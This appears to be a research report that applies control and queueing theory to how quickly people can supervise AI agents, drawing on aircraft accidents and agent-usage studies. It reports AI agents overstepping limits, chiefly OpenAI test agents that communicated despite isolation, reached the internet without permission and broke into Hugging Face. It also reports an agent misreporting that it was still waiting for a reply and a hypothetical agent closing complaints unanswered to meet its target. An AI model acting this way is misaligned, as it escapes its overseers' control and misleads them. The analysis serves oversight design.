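A person supervising an AI agent seems to have an excellent cascade by the rule that the inner loop should be four to ten times faster than the outer one. If the agent carries out an instruction in two minutes and the supervisor revises the instructions once an hour, the inner loop is 30 times faster. Engineers would welcome this gap, but many people who write about AI risk see it as a danger.

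The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they are considering different inner loops. Engineers assume that the inner loop settles on its setpoint, and their stability results for large ratios, including Saberi and Khalil's, depend on this. If the inner loop instead moves away from its setpoint, extra speed makes it diverge faster.

An agent can also settle on the wrong target. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of complaints, and the agent closes them all without answering any. The backlog is now zero, so the inner loop has no error left to correct. Only the outer loop can detect the problem, just as only the outer thermometer shows that the product is cooling while the jacket stays on target. A faster agent closes more complaints before anyone looks.

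*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a mild case of an agent drifting from its purpose. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine and instructed it to make a profit. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to suit the staff. But it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money.

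### The argument from human slowness

Long before AI agents, Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people could lose control of a machine by being too slow, even if it was no more intelligent than they were. A machine may finish a task well before anyone understands how it did it, so criticism comes too late to be useful. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must develop as fast as the machines' performance.

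Wiener thought the power to stop a machine is not enough, because human action depends on feedback. People with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but can't stand because they can't sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, somebody with an off switch may not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory in minutes, so nearly all of the delay came from not noticing the problem.

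Wiener also thought that two controllers on very different timescales would have trouble working together, whichever was faster. This is wrong as a general claim, because cascades with an R of 10 work well in chemical plants. But the essay's practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. It says that if people can't interfere with a machine because its action is too fast and irrevocable, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Engineers seldom have to worry about a jacket loop having the wrong purpose, because its setpoint is a number and leaves little room for misunderstanding.

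Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a more recent argument from the difference in speed. Critch found that people who hear one story of how AI might cause a catastrophe tend to think of a way to prevent that particular catastrophe and then stop worrying, so Critch starts with speed instead. Transistors can switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire. Critch shows people a slow-motion film in which the human figures hardly move, then asks them to imagine AI systems deciding and acting at that relative speed for a year, which would be 10 million years for the AI. Listeners can then see many ways for things to go wrong, and the argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

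Critics reply that the figure compares the speeds of components, a chip's clock at about a billion cycles per second and a neuron that fires about a hundred times per second, and that a whole AI system would have a much smaller advantage. They also point out that physical processes limit machines as well as people. A military drone that no longer waited for human approval could fire sooner, but it would still have to fly to its target. Flying 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. An AI that needs people's cooperation also has to wait for them to act.

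This reply is convincing for factories and drones, but much less so for software, where an agent can delete a database or send a thousand emails with almost no physical delay. Even a slow physical process gives people little protection if nobody can stop it once it has started. The ratio of clock speeds also compares only the time between decisions. A supervisor needs to know how quickly an uncorrected error grows and how soon it does lasting damage, which can't be worked out from transistor speed.

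### Two conditions for steering an agent

Control theory suggests two conditions that a person must meet to keep an agent on course. These conditions are this report's inference and are not an established result about AI.

One condition, the ordinary cascade rule, is that a supervisor should not change instructions faster than the agent can carry them out. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to rework a report. After five minutes the supervisor sees the old mistakes still in the draft and sends a more forceful instruction. The agent was already removing those mistakes, so it now changes too much, and the supervisor has to ask for some of the old text back. An agent that finished in one minute would have avoided the problem, so a faster agent makes this condition easier to meet.

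The other condition is that the supervisory delay must be short compared with the growth of uncorrected error. Supervisory delay is the time from an error to the moment when a person's correction takes effect, and it includes noticing, deciding and acting. Let x be the error, p the rate at which it grows when left alone, θ the supervisory delay and k the strength of the correction. If the correction is proportional to the error as it was θ ago, then

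dx/dt = p x(t) − k x(t − θ)

The correction must at least outweigh the growth, so k has to be greater than p. But if k is too large, the supervisor overcorrects on the basis of old information and the error swings back and forth. As with the tank with dead time, the upper limit comes from finding the frequency ω at which an oscillation keeps a constant size:

k cos(ωθ) = p

k sin(ωθ) = ω

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

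tan(ωθ) / (ωθ) = 1 / (pθ)

For any angle between 0° and 90°, the left side is greater than 1, so there is a solution in that range only if

pθ < 1

Every k between p and p/cos(ωθ) then keeps the error under control. As pθ approaches 1, the upper end of that range falls toward p. When pθ exceeds 1, no value of k works, because any correction strong enough to outweigh the growth is too strong for the delay.

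An error that doubles every 10 minutes has a growth rate p of (ln 2)/10, or 0.069 per minute. The supervisory delay θ must therefore be less than 1/0.069, or 14.4 minutes. The table shows how little room a supervisor has near that limit. Its third column gives the ratio of the strongest correction that works to the weakest. The last column gives the shortest time constant with which the error can die away, θ/(1 − pθ).

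| Supervisory delay | pθ | Strongest correction ÷ weakest | Shortest time constant for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 minutes | 0.1 | 15 | 1.6 minutes |
| 3.6 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 | 4.8 minutes |
| 7.2 minutes | 0.5 | 2.5 | 14 minutes |
| 10.8 minutes | 0.75 | 1.5 | 43 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 0.9 | 1.2 | 130 minutes |
| 14.4 minutes or more | 1 or more | None works | No recovery |

With a delay of 13 minutes, the supervisor can still control the agent in principle. But a correction only 20% stronger than the minimum would make the error oscillate more and more widely, and even with the best correction, a new error would take several hours to fade. A delay of about seven minutes, half the limit, is more realistic.

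Engineers who work with unstable aircraft ask for still more. In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published as Stein (2003), the control engineer Gunter Stein defines a loop's available bandwidth as the highest frequency at which its hardware still behaves predictably. His rule of thumb is that this should be at least ten times the aircraft's growth rate. If one takes 1/θ as the bandwidth of a loop limited mainly by delay, the rule corresponds to a pθ of 0.1, the first row of the table.

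The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, fell short of that factor. Its instability had a growth rate of up to 6 per second, and its available bandwidth was about 40. Several teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because officials relaxed those margins. It completed 374 test flights, so a factor of nearly seven was workable for a carefully tested machine.

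The limit of 1 applies to supervisors who respond only to the size of an error. A supervisor who also responds to how fast the error is growing can raise the limit towards 2, or almost 29 minutes in the example. In theory, a supervisor who could predict the agent exactly could cope with any fixed delay, but a small mistake in the prediction would grow during the delay like any other error.

### The supervision window

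The agent's own response takes up part of the permitted delay. If the agent follows corrections as a single lag with time constant τ, and θ now covers only the person's part of the delay, the limit becomes

p(θ + τ) < 1

An agent with a time constant of five minutes therefore leaves the person 9.4 of the 14.4 minutes. If the agent's time constant is longer than 14.4 minutes, even a supervisor who responds instantly can't steer it with proportional corrections.

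Supervision therefore has a window. Its lower end is the agent's settling time, because a person who changes the instructions sooner hasn't yet seen the effect of the last change. Its upper end is the time to harm, meaning the time from an uncorrected error to damage that nobody can undo. For an error that grows at a steady rate,

time to harm = ln(harmful size / starting size) / p

Suppose an agent has a time constant of two minutes, so it has practically settled after eight. Its errors start at 1% of the harmful size and double every 10 minutes, so the time to harm is 66 minutes. The window then runs from 8 to 66 minutes. A supervisor who only has to notice the error and stop the agent can use nearly all of that time. A supervisor who wants to steer the agent by repeated corrections must also keep the total delay below 14.4 minutes. If they check every eight minutes and take four to respond,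 an error may go uncorrected for 12 minutes. The agent's own two minutes bring the total to 14, just under the limit.

If the same agent became ten times faster in every way, the window would run from 48 seconds to 6.6 minutes. The ratio between its two ends would be the same, but a person who still needed 12 minutes would be too slow. If the agent became faster only at carrying out instructions, while its errors kept growing at the same rate, the window would widen to between 48 seconds and 66 minutes. Engineers mean this second kind of speed when they ask for a faster inner loop.

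Some errors build up steadily instead of compounding. If an agent overpays a supplier by the same amount every day, the error has a growth rate p of zero, so delay alone never makes it impossible to control, provided the corrections are gentle enough. The losses still add up, so the supervisor has to act before the money runs out.

### What happens when pilots respond too late

Balancing a stick on one hand is a simple test of the second condition. Stein notes that a short stick is harder to balance because it falls faster. The lean of a stick one foot long doubles about every 0.12 seconds, which is too fast for most people to correct for long. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, tested the limit more carefully. They asked people to stabilise a simple system that became more and more unstable until each person lost control. The growth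 rate at that point depended mainly on the person's delay, as the pθ limit predicts.

Pilots sometimes run into both limits in flight. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections take effect so late that they drive the motion they are meant to stop. On 25 April 1992, a test pilot flew a YF-22 prototype fighter low over a runway and raised the landing gear to climb away. The aircraft pitched up and down four or five times at a height of about 40 feet, then hit the runway. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was wrecked.

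The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) found no fault in the equipment. Raising the gear had switched the flight computer to more sensitive settings, which its designers had never intended for low, slow flight. *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, 1992), an Aviation Week article on the Air Force's investigation, reports that with the stick fully forward, the new settings commanded four times the pitch rate of the old ones. In the equation, k had risen sharply, though the pilot had not decided to correct more strongly.

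The investigators also measured the lags of the pilot, the tail surfaces and the aircraft, which added up to 0.55 seconds early in the oscillation. One full cycle took 1.1 seconds, so the pilot's corrections came half a cycle late, the worst possible timing. The tail surfaces were soon moving as fast as they could, which added another 0.3 seconds of delay.

Dornheim reports that pilots who tried to capture a target angle aggressively in a YF-22 simulator always set off a large oscillation. They captured it easily when they were gentler, and the oscillation quickly died out if they let go of the stick. This is good evidence for the first condition, since the same aircraft was controllable when pilots gave it time to respond. But the pilot of the real YF-22 thought something had broken, and the aircraft hit the ground about 7.5 seconds after the oscillation began. Supervisors who keep seeing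 their corrections fail may likewise conclude that they need stronger ones.

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, shows the second condition more clearly, because its airframe is unstable and automatic inner loops must keep it under control. A prototype crashed while landing in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993. The same pilot flew both times and survived. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

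In the 1993 crash, the pilot was levelling out of a slow turn when the aircraft rolled further than expected. The pilot's quick corrections made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and the aircraft responded later and later. The automatic stabilising system needed the same surfaces, so it too began to fail. SHK found that the aircraft became uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the pilot began levelling out.

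According to the National Research Council, the delay between a pitch command and the aircraft's response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. Stein puts the first Gripen's growth rate at about half the X-29's, or 3 per second, so a deviation would double every 0.23 seconds. The growth rate times the delay, pθ, would then have risen from less than 0.3 to about 2.4. The comparison is rough, since an aircraft is more complex than the equation and its growth rate varies with speed, but the delay appears to have been well over the limit.

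The Gripen had an alarm for this situation, but it appeared only after the pilot had lost the ability to correct the aircraft. SHK also found that the engineers already knew a pilot could force the aircraft out of control. They had judged that nobody would fly that way, so the pilots' manual didn't mention it.

Saab changed the Gripen's software to restrict the stick's commands when the control surfaces approach their top speed, FlightGlobal reported. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) reports that reaching that speed drastically reduces a stability margin that is normally about 45°. These later accounts suggest that more careful flying was not the main remedy.

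Careful testing may not reveal the limit in advance. The National Research Council describes trials of an F-14 fighter with a backup control system that moved its tail surfaces at less than a third of their normal speed. To find out whether pilots could still refuel in the air, the team brought the aircraft closer to the tanker in small steps. It handled well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket, then pitched violently on contact. In a later flight with a similar result, instruments showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last few seconds, when the task changed from following the tanker to hitting the basket. People supervising an AI agent could be misled in the same way if they tested their oversight only when demands on them were low.

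Pilots who only supervise an autopilot may also have to take over an aircraft whose behaviour has changed without their noticing. Investigators think this happened in October 1994 near Roselawn, Illinois, where ice had made an ATR 72 airliner harder to control. According to the National Research Council, the autopilot masked the deterioration, and the crew never regained stable flight after it disconnected. This accident is closer to supervising an AI agent than the fighter accidents are, because the crew had been watching a machine do the work.

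### Irreversible acts and unpredictable responses

The pilots were continuously correcting a machine governed by the laws of motion. People who supervise AI agents usually give occasional instructions in words, so the pθ limit is at best a rough guide to how long they can wait.

The cascade rule gives no guidance on a single irreversible act. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or transfers money that nobody can recover, the error is complete at once, so it has no growth rate and the time to harm is close to zero. Even a supervisor who responds within a second is too late, and a person can prevent the damage only by checking the action beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a small example from a later trial of the vending-machine agent, when it gave away a games console. A model of the agent's average losses would not have predicted that.

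Agents also don't respond in proportion to a correction. A message that is twice as forceful may have no additional effect, or it may make the agent abandon the whole task, so a person writing to an agent can't set k as the supervisor in the equation can. The delay is uncertain too. The equation assumes that the supervisor eventually sees every error, but if an agent's report leaves out a mistake, the delay lasts until somebody finds it another way.

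The growth rate can change with the situation. Stein's example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where the reaction made more steam and more steam strengthened the reaction. Operating rules prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat, but before the explosion in 1986 the operators were holding the reactor at about 200 megawatts. From the final surge, Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, so the power doubled in less than half a second while the control rods were already moving in at full speed.

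An agent might similarly be easy to correct during routine work and much harder on an unfamiliar task, where one wrong assumption affects every later step. People who based the supervisory delay on a growth rate measured during routine work would then set it too long for the cases where supervision matters most.

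## How fast AI agents run and how fast people respond

Supervisory delay is the time a person takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Companies know a good deal about how long agents work because their software logs it automatically, but they know much less about how long people take to respond. Most studies record whether a person notices an error at all, which is easier to measure than how long it takes them to notice.

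### How long agents work before a person looks

The largest set of measurements comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts a turn as the agent's work from a user's instruction until it finishes, stops to ask a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

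Turning these times into a ratio requires knowing how often an agent acts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. At that pace, a median Claude Code turn would contain three or four actions and a 45-minute turn about 200. Both figures are ratios of decision intervals, so neither is an R, and they combine data from two different agents. Even within one product, the longest turns last 60 times as long as the typical one, so a single average is a poor guide to how often people check.

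Some agents now run for much longer than 45 minutes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in an internal July 2026 test that were still working days after finding the answer to their task. Ordinary users probably see such runs much less often.

Companies have tended to give their agents less autonomy outside coding. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial between July and October 2025. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviews with 20 teams suggested that teams set these limits deliberately, giving up some capability to keep their agents predictable. The survey reached mainly people in the researchers' professional networks, and it is more than a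 year old, so the limits may be looser today.

If each step took 13 seconds, ten steps would take about two minutes, but the person may take far longer to respond. In 15 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent could work without anyone waiting for it. Some agents handled requests in hourly or overnight batches, so their output might sit unread until morning. A step limit can keep a mistake small even when the supervisor is slow, because an agent that has stopped can't add to its error.

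### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, and they do so more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without their approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. A later Anthropic study of sessions up to April 2026 reported that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, and approving every action must become tedious at that rate.

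Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. If every turn lasted the median 45 seconds, experienced users would interrupt once every eight minutes of agent work, and the newer users once every 15 minutes. The true intervals are longer because a few very long turns raise the average turn length above the median.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving actions to monitoring it and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but interruptions may also have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study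 doesn't record how many errors users missed or how long an error had gone on before someone stepped in, so it gives no notice time.

People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions tended to overestimate human involvement. Claude Code partly made up for people's lower involvement in complex work by stopping more often to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When an agent asks about a problem, the notice time for that problem is close to zero, but asking doesn't shorten the notice time for errors the agent doesn't recognise.

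About 0.8% of actions, or one in 125, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that acted every 13 seconds would take one every 27 minutes on average, though irreversible actions probably cluster in a few kinds of work. Most will be harmless, but a person who interrupts the agent eight minutes later can't undo a harmful one.

### How late an error becomes visible

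A supervisor who watches constantly still can't respond to an error until it becomes visible. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the step where the error entered and the step where the failure appeared, which was usually the final answer. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the failure was 67% of the run.

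If the same proportions held in a 45-minute run, the error would occur after about eight minutes and become visible 30 minutes later. A supervisor who looked only at the result would notice the error at least half an hour after it occurred, however quickly they read. This projection is rough because most of the runs studied were attempts to answer a question and took a few dozen steps or fewer.

Someone reading the agents' logs might have noticed sooner. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But such evidence can be easy to overlook. In the 22-minute run, the agent was supposed to ask a colleague where some code was. It sent the question to the wrong person, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. To a supervisor glancing at any of those reports, it would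 have looked like a normal wait.

Claude did the classification, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Human reviewers separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those 88, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the reviewers did. Wang and colleagues point out that the two labels mark slightly different things, since the first wrong step is not necessarily the one whose correction would have saved the run.

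### Whether people catch an error when they look

Frequent checks help only if the checks work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants had unlimited time to read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

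Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a manager who asked them whether their agent's work was sound would have learned very little from the answer.

Time was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer careful checking takes. The two averages are about 14 and 8 times Claude Code's median turn of 45 seconds. These ratios are rough because the human times also include giving instructions and waiting for the agent.

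Programming skill also mattered, and it seems to have helped more than experience with AI agents. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did.

After the first three tasks, the participants learned how their solutions had performed. They then caught 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though their confidence barely changed. Alertness may fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is worrying for anyone who supervises an agent that is nearly always right.

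Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Users who must approve a long series of requests stop reading them closely, which they call approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge it. If they are right, the supervisory delay grows over time even if the agent and the task stay the same. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give this claim little direct support, since frequent users of agents did no worse than others, but a study of 36 people at one point in time could easily miss a slow decline.

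The experiment recorded how long people took but didn't control it, so it can't show whether more time would have helped the people who missed the defects. No study found so far varies how fast an agent runs relative to its supervisor and measures the outcome. A direct test might run the same agent at several speeds, or have people check it at different intervals, and count the errors they miss.

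### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that people can cope with faster work comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews first, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer. With strict controls for other changes at the company, the study attributes a roughly 1.5-fold rise to AI.

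The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. By these measures, quality did not drop suddenly when output doubled.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers still commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

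Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. Or the automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, in which case the company had replaced part of its outer loop without weakening it. The revert rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it reflects only faults that somebody noticed, and people who look less may miss more. He and his colleagues say that their measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems, and they don't rule out a decline in quality.

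The study also measured decision time, which few studies do. After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval or rejection, after adjusting for size. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so reviewers seem to have taken longer to decide on AI-written code when they did look at it.

Data from public software projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI-related code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper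 calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. But it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the changes showed signs of AI, so agents explain at most part of the difference.

In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review than before AI-written ones became common.

### The timing of the Hugging Face incident

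In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Both companies published dates, so this is one of the few cases where it is possible to separate how long people took to notice, to decide and to act.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that add up to about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. On the busiest day, 11 July, there were 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. That is about the pace of the single agent that Wang and colleagues describe, but here many agents produced it together.

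METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. On the busiest day, they averaged about 11 recorded actions each, or one every two hours, but they were also doing much that Hugging Face's records don't show. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or one every six seconds. A supervisor reading the messages as they arrived would have fallen behind almost immediately.

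How long OpenAI took to notice depends on which error one counts from. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for others on 12 May. In late May, one internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and cut off their means of contact. The people in charge didn't know about the earlier observations. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

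The table starts from 8 July, the most favourable of these dates for OpenAI. Its last row uses the shutdown dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Part of the delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agents resume contact, 8 July | Security alert, 19 July | 11 days |
| Decision | Security alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | Less than a day |
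| Action | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | All known work by the main model's family shut down, 23 July | 4 days |

Noticing took nearly three-quarters of the 15 days, or 68 days if counted from the first message on 12 May. After the alert, OpenAI needed another day to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. The time taken to act is also a minimum, because OpenAI found one more running copy of a related model and shut it down on 29 July.

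The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about three days after they resumed contact. If that counts as the moment of harm, OpenAI took almost four times as long to notice as the agents took to cause harm, and the whole delay was five times as long. Once inside, the agents moved faster. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from an OpenAI talk that they went from their first foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alert came eight days after that foothold, about 15 times as long as the agents took to gain control.

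Steering the agents by repeated corrections would have required a much quicker response. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. If "a few" means four, their number doubled about every 43 minutes, and the condition pθ < 1 limits the supervisor's delay to roughly an hour. The growth soon slowed, so this limit applies only to the first evening. OpenAI didn't need to steer the agents, though, because stopping them at any time in the first two days would have prevented the break-in.

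Hugging Face noticed sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the agents had spread through its systems over the weekend. The company used AI to pick out suspicious signals, and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The first use shortens notice time and the second shortens decision time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

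## Three proposals for keeping supervision in time

When an agent can do harm faster than anyone can respond, people can still stay in control by making the agent wait for them, restricting in advance what it can do, or putting an automatic supervisor between themselves and the agent.

### Making agents wait for people

External-reset feedback makes an outer controller wait for a slow inner loop to catch up. Checkpoints do the reverse and make the agent wait for the person. An agent might ask for approval before certain actions, stop after a fixed number of steps, or slow down whenever its reviewers fall behind. While the agent is stopped, a slow review delays the work but does no further damage.

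This matters most when one person reviews the work of many agents, because overload lengthens the supervisory delay. Suppose requests reach a single reviewer at random moments, at an average rate of λ per minute, and the reviewer handles them in order, taking s minutes each on average. The load, ρ = λs, is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Queueing theorists usually start by assuming that review times are so irregular that a half-finished review will on average take as long again as a new one. A new request then takes its own s minutes plus s minutes for each request ahead of it:

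W = s(L + 1)

where W is the mean time from request to decision and L is the average number of requests already there. L is also equal to λW, because λ requests arrive each minute and each stays for W minutes. Substituting this gives

W = s / (1 − ρ)

The table applies the formula to a review that takes two minutes.

| Reviewer's load | Mean time to a decision | One request in 20 takes longer than |
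|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 95% | 40 minutes | 2 hours |

A reviewer at 95% load has three minutes less free time per hour than one at 90%, but takes twice as long to respond. If an error doubles every 10 minutes, the wait in the queue alone reaches the 14.4-minute limit on steering at 86% load, and the safer seven-minute limit at about 72%. The reviewer should therefore be idle more than a quarter of the time, which a manager might easily mistake for waste.

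The queue is shorter when reviews vary less in length. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time at 90% load would be 11 minutes instead of 20. Adding a second reviewer helps more. If two people shared the work that kept one person 90% busy, the mean time would fall to 2.5 minutes. Bursts of requests make the queue longer.

The review queue can't grow without limit if agents stop work while they wait. At the rates measured in the previous section, an agent that acts every 13 seconds and asks only about irreversible actions would make a request every 27 minutes. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each request could serve nine such agents with a mean delay of 6 minutes, twelve with a delay of 18 minutes, and thirteen with a delay of 50 minutes. With fourteen, requests would arrive faster than the reviewer could answer them, and the queue would keep growing if the agents carried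 on with other work. If they stopped instead, 28 agents would each work for 27 minutes and then wait about half an hour. The company would lose half of its agents' output, but no irreversible action would go ahead without a review.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. A rule tying the agents' speed to the length of the queue would prevent this failure.

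The main objection is that people under pressure approve requests without reading them. If a reviewer at 90% load spends one minute on each request instead of two, the mean delay falls from 20 minutes to less than two. A manager who monitored only the delay would see a great improvement. But in the experiment with silent defects, people who missed a defect had spent about half as long on the task as people who caught one.

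Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that where checkpoints are placed matters more than how many there are. They would concentrate people's attention before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, when the agent is very uncertain, and when the action affects somebody other than the user. Developers seldom publish where their checkpoints are. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described the agents' access to tools, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints were. Some developers may have checkpoints that they don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo chose unusually detailed documents, so a typical document probably reveals even less.

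Stopping an agent also has risks. An agent halted while moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", which for an agent may mean letting it finish or undo the current operation first.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A company can also delay its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. The limit is meant to prevent the extreme case, where each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the process.

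Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) links the difference in length to pressure from investors and competitors.

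The wait limits how often the cycle can repeat. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows at most four. This limit changes little while each model takes many months to develop, but it would matter a great deal if AI shortened development to a few weeks. The wait also gives people time to test a model before its work goes into a successor. They might need more than 14 days if a problem is hard to detect, since OpenAI took at least 15 days to notice and stop its agents in July.

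Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI would pass beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations. The waits would then add 84 days, and Häggström would prefer that the company stop altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model, whose results are very uncertain, to estimate the effect of applying the wait throughout the period of rapid improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

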